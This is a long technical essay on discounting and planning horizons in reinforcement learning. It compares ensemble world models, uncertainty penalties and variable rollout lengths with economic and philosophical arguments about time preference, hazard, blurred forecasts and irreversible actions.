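The policy may depend on everything the agent has seen since it started, not only the present state. The agent can therefore plan to find out which model is right and change its behaviour accordingly.

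Ni and colleagues use the example of a choice between two slot machines, or arms, repeated 100 times. The known arm pays 1 with probability 0.5. The recordings contain only that arm, so they don't show how often the other one pays. When a group of models was trained on these recordings, their predictions differed roughly ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the known one.

Suppose the models' average predicted reward is 0.6 for the unseen arm, with a disagreement of 0.2, and 0.5 for the known arm, with a disagreement of 0.02. With λ = 1, the unseen arm scores 0.40 and the known arm 0.48. Any λ above about 0.56 makes the agent choose the known arm on every pull. The agent then never gathers evidence about the unseen arm, so its total reward over the 100 pulls is about 50, even if the unseen arm gives a reward nine times in ten.

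Now suppose an agent without a penalty tries the unseen arm ten times and then keeps whichever arm looks better. If the unseen arm pays 90 per cent of the time, this agent earns about 90. If it pays 10 per cent of the time, the agent earns about 46, only 4 less than the cautious one. The agents that Ni and colleagues trained also lost a little when the unseen arm was worse and gained a lot when it was better. A lower discount factor would not help the cautious agent, because its mistake has nothing to do with delay.

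The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 copies of the world model and uses a single copy throughout each rollout, so that the rollout follows one consistent version of the world. It gives the agent a memory and applies no uncertainty penalty. Without a penalty, long rollouts became essential because they reduce the weight of the terminal value, the part of the total most prone to overestimation. That weight is γᴴ after H steps. At γ = 0.99, it is 95 per cent after five steps, 53 per cent after 64 and less than 1 per cent after 512.

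Long rollouts usually suffer from compounding error, and NEUBAY limits this in two ways. The models rescale their internal signals so that one step can move the predicted state only a limited distance. In a test on the half-cheetah, predictions diverged after about ten steps without this rescaling. The algorithm also stops a rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Otherwise, a rollout continues until the episode ends. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the length reached by a quarter of rollouts ranged from 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

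Ni and colleagues then shortened the rollouts by making the stopping rule stricter.

| Rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | Average score on 12 D4RL data sets |
|---|---|
| The highest level in the recordings | 80.1 |
| The level that 99.9% of the recordings stay below | 69.6 |
| The level that 99% stay below | 45.1 |
| The level that 90% stay below | 22.5 |

With the strictest rule, scores fell almost to zero on 16 data sets across Ni and colleagues' benchmarks. In the failed cases, as in the edge-of-reach study, the estimated values were far higher than the results the agents achieved. A shorter horizon therefore made these agents overestimate values more. Ni and colleagues recommend a lower discount factor or slower learning when estimated values rise too high.

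NEUBAY achieved the best average score on seven of the 33 data sets, and three of those gains were statistically significant, but it didn't have the highest average on any of the four groups of tasks. It scored 80.1 on the 12 D4RL data sets, against 83.6 for VIPO, and 28.8 on maze navigation, against 64.9 for the best model-based method. It was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality data sets and five of seven medium-quality data sets with moderate coverage, but on only three of 15 that recorded a narrow range of behaviour.

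Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had similar results. A small penalty made little difference to the average D4RL score, and a heavy one cut it to 57.4, but the right one raised the score on one hopper data set from 54.2 to 105.8. The right penalty is hard to find. Ni and colleagues, like the researchers they compare themselves with, tuned settings for each data set by testing agents in the real environment, which an engineer with only recorded data cannot do. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty for safety-critical uses.

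### Horizons that vary from state to state

NEUBAY's stopping rule gives the agent a long horizon where its model is reliable and a short one elsewhere. Other methods also vary the horizon, but without training 100 models. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* learns how much error will accumulate from each state by treating the model's one-step error as a reward. The agent then averages its value estimates over all horizons up to a maximum, giving less weight to those with a larger expected error. In a test in a maze of four rooms, the model was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. An agent with a fixed horizon diverged, while the adaptive agent planned further ahead in the good rooms and did better than an agent without a model.

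*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) ends each rollout where it would leave the region in which the model is certain. Within that region, if a policy's return in the model improves by more than a fixed margin, its return in the real environment is guaranteed to improve too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that ending the task in uncertain regions, with no reward afterwards, is equivalent to planning with a HALT state that gives zero reward. This kind of variable horizon is therefore a form of uncertainty penalty, but it is cautious only if the rewards it cuts off would have been positive overall. If they would have been negative, the planner will prefer the HALT state, which is one reason MOReL gives that state a large negative reward.

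These methods need a reliable signal of where the model is wrong, and *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) shows how such signals can fail. For example, when the models in an ensemble are too simple to represent the environment, enough data may lead them all to the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement disappears while the error remains.

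The test problem is a hallway in which each step to the right costs 1. The agent wins a prize if it reaches the far end when a status light is at full intensity, and two prize lights then switch on. The model's only input is the current observation, which isn't enough to predict when the status light will reach full intensity. It therefore predicts that each prize light will be one-third on, which never happens. An agent that planned five steps ahead with this model never learned to go right. It still failed when the horizon was cut to two steps, only one of which came from the model. An agent that learned without any model succeeded.

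Talvitie and colleagues then let the agent use the model only where it seemed reliable. Variation in the predicted next state was a poor guide, because the status light was always hard to predict but seldom mattered. Variation in the predicted value worked better. A model that gives each prize light a one-in-three chance gives the prize a chance of one in nine, so simulated outcomes vary enough to show that the model is uncertain. With ten prize lights instead of two, the same model gives the prize a chance of one in 59,049. Forty simulated rollouts almost never include the prize, so the predictions look consistent and the agent relies on a model that is just as wrong. Their solution, bounding-box inference, calculates the lowest and highest values the model allows, however unlikely, and treats a wide gap as a warning.

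*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) varies the discount factor without using a world model. A small neural network chooses a factor between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state, which corresponds to effective horizons between 10 and 1,000 steps. If this network were trained to make value predictions accurate, it could reduce its error by making the prediction target depend less on the future, because the factor is part of that target. In the paper's tests, this training produced almost the same factor in every state. AdaGamma instead trains the network by comparing the one-step estimate with a sum of rewards over several steps, calculated with a separate factor.

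On a simulated humanoid, AdaGamma raised a standard algorithm's score from 5,371 to 6,908, though a simpler rule based on uncertainty reached 6,606. On a task with hazards, the average cost of unsafe behaviour fell from 52.5 to 29.4, but costs varied so much that the gain is uncertain. Wang and colleagues tested the method for four weeks in a live recommender system at JD Logistics, where it did significantly better than the standard algorithm. A state-dependent discount factor, like a uniform one, shrinks delayed losses as well as delayed gains.

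### Four responses to an unreliable model

The table compares the main options for an engineer who has a learned model and limited data.

| Response | What it needs | When it does best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower discount factor everywhere | One number to tune | Little data, spread evenly over the actions, and few important delayed effects | Gives up reliable distant rewards along with doubtful ones |
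| Fixed short rollouts | A good terminal value | Models that are accurate for a few steps | Overestimates states at the cut-off, even with an exact model |
| Uncertainty penalty | A measure of the model's error and a weight for it | Recordings of good behaviour that cover a narrow range of actions | Never tries actions that might be better, and misses errors that all the copies share |
| Averaging over models | A varied set of models, long rollouts and a memory | Poor recordings, when the agent can safely experiment later | Does badly when the set of models leaves out the true one |

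None of these methods is designed for a rare disaster that the recordings don't contain. Suppose the delivery robot can take a goods lift for an immediate reward of 3, or deliver the letter for a reward of 1. On one ride in 1,000 the lift falls, and the reward is −10,000. The average reward for taking the lift is about −7. But 100 recorded rides have a 90 per cent chance of including no fall, and a model built from such recordings gives falls a probability of zero.

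Neither a lower discount factor nor a shorter rollout helps, since the reward for taking the lift is immediate. If the damage came later, after a cable had frayed for months, both changes would reduce the weight the planner gives it, even if the model predicted it correctly.

The copies of the model have all learned from the same 100 safe rides, so their predictions agree, and a penalty based on disagreement is close to zero. The penalty of 2/√n is 0.2, which leaves the lift worth 2.8, so the robot takes it. A penalty can prevent this only if someone tells the planner how bad the worst outcome could be. After 100 safe rides, the chance of a fall could be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Multiplied by a loss of 10,000, that gives a penalty of 300, and the robot would need about 15,000 safe rides before it preferred the lift to the letter. The same rule would make it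 refuse most other actions unless it knew which ones could not lead to disaster.

An agent that averages over models does no better if it learned them all from the safe rides. The designer can protect it by assuming that the lift can fall and including models that allow for this. If the designer treats every chance of a fall as equally likely beforehand, the average estimate of that chance after 100 safe rides is 1 in 102. The expected loss is then 98, so the robot takes the letter.

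The copies of the model will probably disagree about a lift that the robot has never used, so a penalised planner will probably avoid it, even without any information about falls. An agent that averages over models may instead ride the lift to find out whether it is useful, as it would try the unseen slot machine. That agent loses about 4 from ten bad pulls, but the robot loses 10,000 from a single fall.

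## Impatience, the risk of interruption and blurred forecasts: three reasons to discount

With an uncertainty penalty, an engineer can see which step of a plan the planner penalized, but a low discount factor doesn't provide this information. If the delivery robot hands over the letter and ignores a parcel worth 3 that is ten steps away, an observer can't tell whether the discounting reflects impatience, the risk of interruption or blurred forecasts.

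The company may care less about a delivery simply because it comes later. It may care just as much, but expect that the customer could cancel or the robot could break down on the way. Or the robot's forecast of the parcel's value may be so vague that it values the parcel like an average errand. Economists call these reasons pure time preference, hazard and as-if discounting. Any of them can lead the robot to choose the letter, but only the last two involve uncertainty about the future.

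### Caring less because it comes later

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. Someone may prefer £100 now for other reasons, such as being able to earn interest on it or expecting to be richer next year and need it less.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He weighted earlier and later enjoyment equally, and called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, counts Sidgwick (*The Methods of Ethics*, 1907) among the many others who treat this impartiality as an axiom. On this view, the value of curing someone's headache doesn't depend on the year, if the person and the circumstances are the same.

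Greaves also reports an argument against pure time preference that doesn't assume impartiality. In it, Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected, but a positive rate of pure time preference can still rank the later life below the earlier one.

Defenders of a positive rate answer that impartiality would require too much sacrifice. Under Ramsey's own rule, a family with an income of £500 a year would save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The economist Kenneth Arrow later calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a zero rate would require people to save more than two thirds of their income. But according to Greaves, the sacrifice is smaller if technical progress is faster, or if extra income adds less to the welfare of people already well off.

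In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit replies that a limit on sacrifice is not a reason to discount. Suppose people could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, with the same sacrifice. Discounting can still lead them to prevent the minor one.

Another defence of discounting is that if it is permissible to care more about one's children than about strangers, perhaps it is also permissible to care more about the next generation than about remote ones. Parfit objects that such a preference should level off, because it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should matter more than the sixteenth. He also objects that it does not justify causing serious harm, since a government that expects deaths from nuclear tests may not move the tests abroad so that foreigners die instead. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, takes up both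 objections and suggests that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected reasons of this personal kind. Such reasons would support discounting by relationship, and by time only because later generations are usually more distant relatives.

There is also a technical reason to discount. If rewards go on forever, their undiscounted sum may be infinite, and then a planner can't rank its options. Engineers have the same reason to keep a robot's true discount factor below 1. Greaves notes the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small discount rate is enough to solve this problem.

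Pure time preference belongs in the true discount factor because it concerns what counts as a good outcome. If the company values later deliveries less, its true factor is already lower than 0.99. Pure time preference therefore cannot justify setting the planning factor below the true one.

### Discounting for doubt, not for delay

People often defend a discount rate on the grounds that distant effects are less certain. Parfit thinks this confuses whether a prediction about the further future is less likely to be correct with whether the predicted effect matters less if the prediction is correct. Such predictions are often less likely to be correct, but it doesn't follow that the effects matter less when they are.

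Parfit's example is radiation that escapes from stored waste. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for as much as nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit gives more than a billion, which is too high for that rate.) Someone might expect far fewer deaths because doctors will have found a remedy by then. This would be a good reason to worry less now, but it would not show that the deaths that do occur matter less.

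Parfit concludes that people should discount a prediction according to how likely it is to be false, whatever its date. Uncertainty increases only roughly with delay, not by a fixed percentage every year. Some predictions become more certain over a longer period. We can't be sure whether a particular forty-year-old will die within ten years, but they will almost certainly die within a hundred. Parfit points out that the people we owe most to also tend to live near us, yet no one wants to discount the effects of our actions by a fixed percentage for each yard of distance.

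Rathnam and colleagues made a similar criticism of lowering the planning discount factor, which treats every action as equally uncertain. An uncertainty penalty is closer to what Parfit recommends, if it measures the uncertainty correctly.

### A known risk of interruption

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that waits beside a bush for raspberries to ripen. At any moment a flock of crows may arrive and eat them all. Even if the bird cares as much about a later meal as an immediate one, it should value the raspberries less the longer they take to ripen.

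The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the crows come, given that they haven't come yet. Suppose it is constant and the bird knows it. If we divide a wait of length t into n short intervals, the chance that no crows come in a given interval is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance that none come during the whole wait is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). A meal worth V after the wait is therefore worth Ve^(−λt) on average.

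A constant hazard rate λ is equivalent to ordinary discounting by γ = e^(−λ) per step. A hazard rate of 0.05 gives a discount factor of 0.951 and an effective horizon of about 20 steps. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show that an agent that discounts by γ in a safe world assigns each policy exactly the same value as an agent that doesn't discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step.

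A discount rate based on the risk of interruption can be very low. The Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, accepted the ethical case for a zero rate of pure time preference. But as Greaves explains, it discounted future welfare by 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the risk that humanity becomes extinct for reasons unrelated to climate change. At that rate, welfare a century away still counts for about 90 per cent of its value.

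### A risk of unknown size

The blackbird may not know how often crows come. In 1998, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out how an agent should discount if the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Suppose the agent's prior belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. To find the chance that the reward survives until time t, the agent averages e^(−λt) over all the possible rates:

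∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is called hyperbolic discounting. The table compares it with discounting for a known hazard rate, with k and λ both equal to 0.05.

| Steps until the reward | Known hazard rate of 0.05 | Unknown hazard rate with a mean of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

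The two agents expect the same hazard on average, but the one that doesn't know the rate gives a reward 100 steps away about 25 times as much weight, because crows may be rare. If λ is 0.01, the reward has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 steps, and low rates like this contribute most of the average chance of survival. The longer the reward survives, the stronger the evidence that the hazard is low. After 100 steps without crows, the agent's estimate of λ has fallen from 0.05 to 0.008.

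Uncertainty about the size of a risk can therefore be a reason to plan further ahead. An engineer who converts the average hazard into a fixed discount factor will undervalue the distant future, even if the average is right.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made a parallel argument about interest rates, which depend on unknowns such as future technology and the state of the environment. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent. A benefit of 1 after 100 years is worth 0.37 now at 1 per cent and about 0.001 at 7 per cent, or 0.18 on average. Discounting at the average rate, 4 per cent, would give only 0.02. Weitzman argued for averaging the discount factors, not the rates. The effective rate then falls towards the lowest possible one as the horizon lengthens.

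This argument is less secure than Sozou's. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the effective discount rate rises with time if one averages a project's future value instead of its present value. Greaves reports that most economists in the debate accept something like Weitzman's conclusion but disagree about why.

### Changing one's mind as the date approaches

Hyperbolic discounting is often associated with impulsiveness. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million today over a promised $1.1 million tomorrow, but would wait for the larger sum if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. Sozou's agent can make the same pair of choices, but after waiting a year it will still prefer the larger sum, provided that both rewards are still available. For two rewards due at times T and T′, the weight of the later one relative to the earlier one is (1 + kT)/(1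 + kT′), and this ratio doesn't change as the agent waits.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved a general version of this for people who update their beliefs correctly and whose lives, or rewards, might end at any time. If their pure time preference is a constant rate per year, they stick to their plans whatever the pattern of the risk. Their apparent discount rate at any time is the sum of that constant rate and the hazard rate, so they become more patient about distant choices if and only if the hazard rate falls over time.

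But people do change their minds. In February, someone may prefer spending seven hours on a tax return on 1 April to spending eight hours on it on 15 April, and then put it off when April comes. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, because people should become more patient as time passes without an interruption. Halevy's result implies that they would keep to the plan, so either way the model needs something else to explain the delay.

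Dasgupta and Maskin propose uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose that crows arrive at a rate of 10 per cent an hour, and that the blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. Raspberries worth 4 should ripen after five hours and blackberries worth 5 after ten. The raspberries have a 40 per cent chance of ripening early and the blackberries 80 per cent, with early ripening equally likely at any point in the wait. At the start, the blackberries have the higher expected value, 2.90 against 2.71. If nothing has ripened after almost five hours, some of the blackberries' chances to ripen early have passed. They are then worth 3.63 and the raspberries 4, so the bird should switch even though its tastes haven't changed.

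### Learning agents with several horizons

Fedus and colleagues built Sozou's result into a reinforcement learning agent. Standard methods need a constant discount factor, because they calculate a state's value from the value of the state that follows. But a hyperbolic discount is a weighted average of ordinary ones:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1).

The agent therefore learns values for several discount factors at the same time and combines them with these weights.

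They tested this in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path i has a reward of i and takes i² steps. In each episode, the environment draws a hidden hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The average value of a path is then i/(1 + 0.05i²), which is highest for paths 4 and 5, at 2.22 each. A planner that assumes the hazard rate always equals its average picks path 3, which has an average value of 2.07.

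The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, while every single discount factor in the comparison had an error of at least 0.566. A factor of 0.975 still led to the best path, so a well-chosen single factor can be enough for one decision. The hyperbolic agent's advantage depends on the prior over hazards being right. When the real hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the factor of 0.975.

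On Atari video games, the hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games. However, an agent that learned the same set of values but acted on a single ordinary discount factor did about as well. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from learning over several horizons at once, which seems to help the network represent the game. Their only evidence for hyperbolic discounting itself therefore comes from Pathworld, where the hazards were designed to suit hyperbolic discounting.

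### When the agent's own actions change the risk

Discounting matches the risk of interruption only if that risk is the same in every state and for every action. A single discount factor, exponential or hyperbolic, gives two equally long routes to the same parcel the same value, even if the robot is much more likely to break down on one of them.

Representing the risk of interruption only by a fixed discount factor also leaves out the benefit of reducing that risk. Suppose a robot is ten steps from delivering a parcel worth 3. A worn part gives it a 5 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, and it can spend one step on a repair that cuts this to 1 per cent. The parcel is worth 3 × 0.95¹⁰ = 1.80 if the robot sets off immediately, and 3 × 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ = 2.58 if it has the repair first. But if the engineer represents the present risk only by a discount factor of 0.95, the planner treats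 the repair as a delay, values the parcel at 3 × 0.95¹¹ = 1.71 after it, and skips the repair.

The Stern Review avoided a similar problem by leaving climate change out of its estimate of extinction risk. If its discount rate had included the risk of extinction from climate change, a more dangerous climate would have reduced the value the review placed on preventing distant harm.

Discounting for hazard also makes sense only for consequences that the interruption would cancel. A robot that breaks down will not collect the reward for delivering the parcel. But if it left a tap running, the water will keep flooding the floor, so the chance of a breakdown is no reason to give the flood less weight. A designer can avoid both problems by including breakdowns in the world model, with a probability that depends on what the agent does. The planner can then weigh the repair and the flood like any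 other consequences.

### Seeing the future less clearly

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, explain seemingly impatient behaviour without assuming that people prefer earlier rewards or risk being interrupted before later ones. In one of their examples, a driver sees a pothole in the distance, thinks it is small and hits it. The driver cared about the impact but couldn't judge the pothole's size in time.

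In their model, an event t steps away has a true value u. The agent's forecast is s = u + error. The error is zero on average, and its variance is σ²t, so it grows in proportion to the distance. The agent also knows from experience that events of this kind have an average value of μ and a variance of v. To combine the forecast with this experience, it gives each a weight proportional to 1/variance. The forecast's share of the weight is

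D(t) = (1/σ²t)/(1/σ²t + 1/v) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/v,

and the agent's best estimate is μ + D(t)(s − μ). Because the forecast errors cancel out on average, the average estimate is μ + D(t)(u − μ).

If μ is zero, this is D(t)u. The agent then behaves as if it discounted hyperbolically, although it cares equally about every moment. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting. The formula is the same as Sozou's, but here α measures how noisy the forecasts are compared with how much events vary, not the risk that the reward won't arrive.

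If μ isn't zero, the two can give very different results. The table uses α = 0.1 and μ = 1. The last column applies the same D(t) as an ordinary discount.

| True value | Average estimate 10 steps ahead | Average estimate 90 steps ahead | Discounted value 90 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

A discount shrinks every value towards zero, while a blurred forecast moves it towards the usual value. Blurring therefore makes an event worth 0.5 look better from further away. More worryingly, from 90 steps away, an event worth −1 looks almost as good as one worth 3. An agent with such forecasts would choose the harmful event over nothing, whereas an agent that discounted it would still refuse.

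The pothole example shows how this can cause damage. Suppose swerving early means a loss of 2 and hitting the pothole means a loss of 4. Hitting a pothole causes a loss of 1 on average, with a variance of 1, and the forecast error has a variance of 9. The forecast then gets a weight of only 0.1, so the driver estimates the loss from hitting this pothole at 1.3 on average and doesn't swerve. This was the right decision given what the driver knew, and the damage came from the poor forecast.

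Gabaix and Laibson cite several experiments that fit their account. Monkeys discounted delayed rewards by about 10 per cent a second in an abstract task on a computer screen, but hardly at all in a foraging task with similar timing. People chose more patiently when they had an extra hour to think before dividing work between now and later. Gabaix and Laibson also note that people with higher scores on intelligence tests tend to be more patient, but this is weaker evidence, since the two could be linked for other reasons.

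### The shape of the blur in a world model

If a world model makes a small, random and independent error at each step, and old errors neither stretch nor shrink, as with the robot on the flat floor, the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each step instead multiplies old errors by the stretch factor L and adds a new error with variance w, the variance after t steps is w(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾). The table shows how much weight a forecast should get when w/v = 0.1, assuming that errors in an event's value are proportional to errors in the predicted position.

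| Stretch factor L | Weight of a forecast 10 steps ahead | Weight of a forecast 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.00006 |

Gabaix and Laibson show that as-if discounting has a constant rate only if the variance of the error grows exponentially, an assumption they call "heroic" for people. It is more plausible for a world model of an unstable system. With L = 1.05, the weight eventually falls by about 9 per cent per step, as it would with a discount factor of 0.91, so a constant planning factor roughly matches how forecasts lose their value. But if errors shrink, the weight levels off at about 0.66, and any planning factor below 1 will eventually give the forecasts too little weight.

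### Telling the reasons apart

Choices alone may not reveal why an agent discounts. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a social scientist who fits a discount function to the choices of a patient agent whose forecasts are blurred and for whom the usual value of events is zero. The scientist recovers D(t) and mistakes it for a preference. Telling the possible reasons apart requires changing the agent's circumstances and seeing how its choices respond.

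| Test | Pure time preference | Hazard | Blurred forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets better information about a distant reward | No change | Depends on what it learns about the risk | The agent discounts less, and not at all with perfect foresight |
| Someone guarantees that the reward will arrive | No change | The agent stops discounting | No change, if it is still unsure of the reward's value |
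| A distant event has a positive value, but less than usual for its kind | The agent undervalues it | The agent undervalues it | The agent overvalues it |

Information can raise or lower the discount rate of an agent that discounts for hazard. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a merchant who gets to know a customer may find that the customer pays reliably and offer more credit, or find the opposite and offer less.

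Researchers can also measure perceived hazard directly, by asking people how likely they think a delayed reward is to arrive. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* uses this method to test Sozou's idea that people value a delayed reward at its expected value. If they do, their doubts about receiving it should account for all their discounting. Any further discounting would have to come from something else, such as impatience.

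A wish to limit one's own future choices is another clue, but it reveals only the kind of impatience in which preferences change with time, as when someone deletes a chess game to avoid playing too much. Someone who is impatient at a constant rate has no reason to limit their future choices, and neither does someone with blurred forecasts, who expects to see more clearly later.

Agents can discount future rewards for more than one reason. Any discounting that remains when an agent has perfect information and a guarantee that the reward will arrive is pure time preference. In principle, engineers can run this test more cleanly on a planner than psychologists can on people, because engineers can replace the planner's world model with an exact simulator.

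### Humility or indifference

Suppose an engineer lowers the delivery robot's planning factor to 0.8 because the robot has little data, and later gives it an exact model in which the parcel is certain to arrive. If the factor stays at 0.8, the robot still delivers the letter, as if the company cared little about deliveries made later.

An uncertainty penalty passes this test because it shrinks as the robot gains experience. Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation partly passes it. The best factor tends to rise with the amount of data, so an engineer who repeats the procedure will gradually lengthen the horizon, but by the same amount everywhere.

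The other sign of humility is the value an agent falls back on when it knows little. Lowering the planning factor amounts to assuming that the agent's influence fades, so it shrinks the estimated difference a distant choice makes towards zero. This is reasonable if such choices usually turn out to be neutral. But suppose that entering a chemical store usually ends badly, with an average value of −5, and that the robot's forecast for one distant visit is +1. With D(t) = 0.1, Gabaix and Laibson's model gives an estimate of −5 + 0.1 × 6 = −4.4, and the robot stays out. A planner that shrinks the forecast towards zero by the same factor values the visit at +0.1, so the robot goes in unless it has a better option.

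A short horizon is therefore a sound response to ignorance only if the planner's uncertainty grows with distance at about the rate the discount factor implies, the usual result of a distant choice is close to neutral, and someone raises the factor as the model improves. If nobody raises it, the robot will keep passing over parcels it could deliver with certainty.

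## Long-run consequences that are easy to predict and that short-horizon planners discard

Some predictions remain reliable far into the future. In January, Londoners can be almost certain that July will be warmer, even though they can't predict whether it will rain on 20 July. The weather on a given day depends on the exact state of the atmosphere beforehand, and small errors in measuring that state grow until, after a few weeks, a forecast is no better than assuming the usual weather for the season. The difference between summer and winter depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis, which hardly changes in a human lifetime.

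Other long-run effects are predictable because something builds up or runs out. A debt of £1,000 at 5 per cent interest grows to about £4,300 in 30 years if nobody repays it, whatever the economy does. A mine with 1,000 tonnes of ore that produces 50 tonnes a year will last 20 years. Brake pads get thinner with every stop, and an extinct species does not come back. Predicting these effects doesn't require a step-by-step forecast, so compounding error doesn't affect the predictions.

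Averaging can also make a long-range prediction more accurate than a short-range one. Suppose a model's errors in predicting monthly rainfall are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 mm. The error in its predicted average over 100 months then has a standard deviation of 2 mm. This doesn't work if the errors have a common cause, such as a faulty rain gauge.

A low planning discount factor reduces the weight of next July's rain and next July's warmth by the same amount.

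### The drained reservoir

Suppose an agent manages a reservoir and makes one decision a month. It can drain the reservoir, which gives a reward of 10 and nothing afterwards, or use the water steadily, which gives a reward of 1 every month. With a true discount factor of 0.99, draining is worth 10 and steady use is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A planner with a discount factor of β values steady use of the reservoir at 1/(1 − β), which is more than the value of draining it, 10, only if β is above 0.9. Any planner with a lower factor drains the reservoir and has a planning loss of 90. In Jiang and colleagues' random problems, the factors that worked best on average are all well below 0.9.

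Errors in predicting the monthly inflow hardly matter here. If the reward from steady use averages 1 but varies independently from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.5, the discounted total averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Even a large, lasting error would not change the choice, because if steady use yielded only 0.2 a month, it would still be worth 20, twice as much as draining.

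The choice depends on the coarse fact that an empty reservoir stays empty. A planner given this fact and the true discount factor does not need to simulate the water level month by month. It can also safely use an uncertainty penalty, because deducting 0.5 from every month of steady use would still leave that option worth 50.

### Why irreversible actions break the justification

Rathnam and colleagues proved that lowering the discount factor amounts to assuming that an action's influence fades. For the reservoir, the assumption is that it may refill whatever the agent did. Planning with a factor of 0.9 leads to the same choices as keeping the true factor of 0.99 but assuming that an empty reservoir has a 1 in 11 chance of being full again each month.

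In that imaginary world, a full reservoir is worth 100 and an empty one is worth 90, because it refills after 11 months on average. Draining gives 10 now and leaves an empty reservoir worth 90, for a total of 100. Steady use is also worth 100, so a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between the two. Lower discount factors imply faster refilling.

| Planning factor | Value of steady use | Planner's choice | Monthly chance of refilling that the factor implies |
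|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Drain | 49% |
| 0.8 | 5 | Drain | 19% |
| 0.9 | 10 | Either | 9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | Steady use | 4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | Steady use | 0% |

If the reservoir had a better than 1 in 11 chance of refilling each month, draining it would be the right choice at the true discount factor too. The choice depends on how long the effect lasts, not how far away it is, and the effect of an irreversible action is permanent. Parfit's advice to discount a prediction by its chance of being false, whatever its date, would give the empty reservoir almost its full weight.

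More recordings from an operator who never drained the reservoir may not correct the mistake, even if the engineer chooses the planning factor by cross-validation, because none of them include an empty reservoir. The engineer has to learn from other reservoirs or from a hydrologist that an empty reservoir stays empty, and then find a way to include this in the plan.

### Giving a one-step learner the missing term

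A planner that looks only one step ahead can still make the right choice if an engineer supplies a terminal value, which is an estimate of what the reservoir is worth after that step. Draining gives 10 now and leaves a reservoir worth nothing. Steady use gives 1 now and leaves a reservoir worth v, for a total of 1 + 0.99v, which is more than 10 if v is above about 9.1. The true v is 100, so the engineer's estimate could be almost eleven times too low without changing the choice.

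Some health apps have to decide several times a day whether to send a message, such as a suggestion to go for a walk. A message may help immediately, but people who get too many may stop responding. Because each person provides little, noisy data, designers often use a contextual bandit, which considers only the immediate effect of each message. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) says that most delayed effects in such apps are likely to come from habituation and burden, and suggests adding a penalty for sending a message.

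Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed a correction of this kind for HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity up to five times a day. In an earlier trial with 37 adults, suggestions had less effect on people who had recently received many. The new version summarises recent messages in a single number, the dosage. At each decision time the dosage shrinks by 5 per cent, then rises by 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision. The effect of one suggestion on the dosage therefore halves in a little under three days.

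The app plans with a deliberately crude model of the future, in which suggestions affect later rewards only through the dosage. From this model it calculates

η(x) = γ[H(x, 0) − H(x, 1)],

where x is the present dosage, H(x, 1) is the expected future reward after sending a suggestion, and H(x, 0) is the expected future reward after sending nothing. The app then estimates the probability that the immediate benefit of a suggestion is greater than η(x), and sends one with that probability, within limits of 10 and 80 per cent. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which η(x) is always zero.

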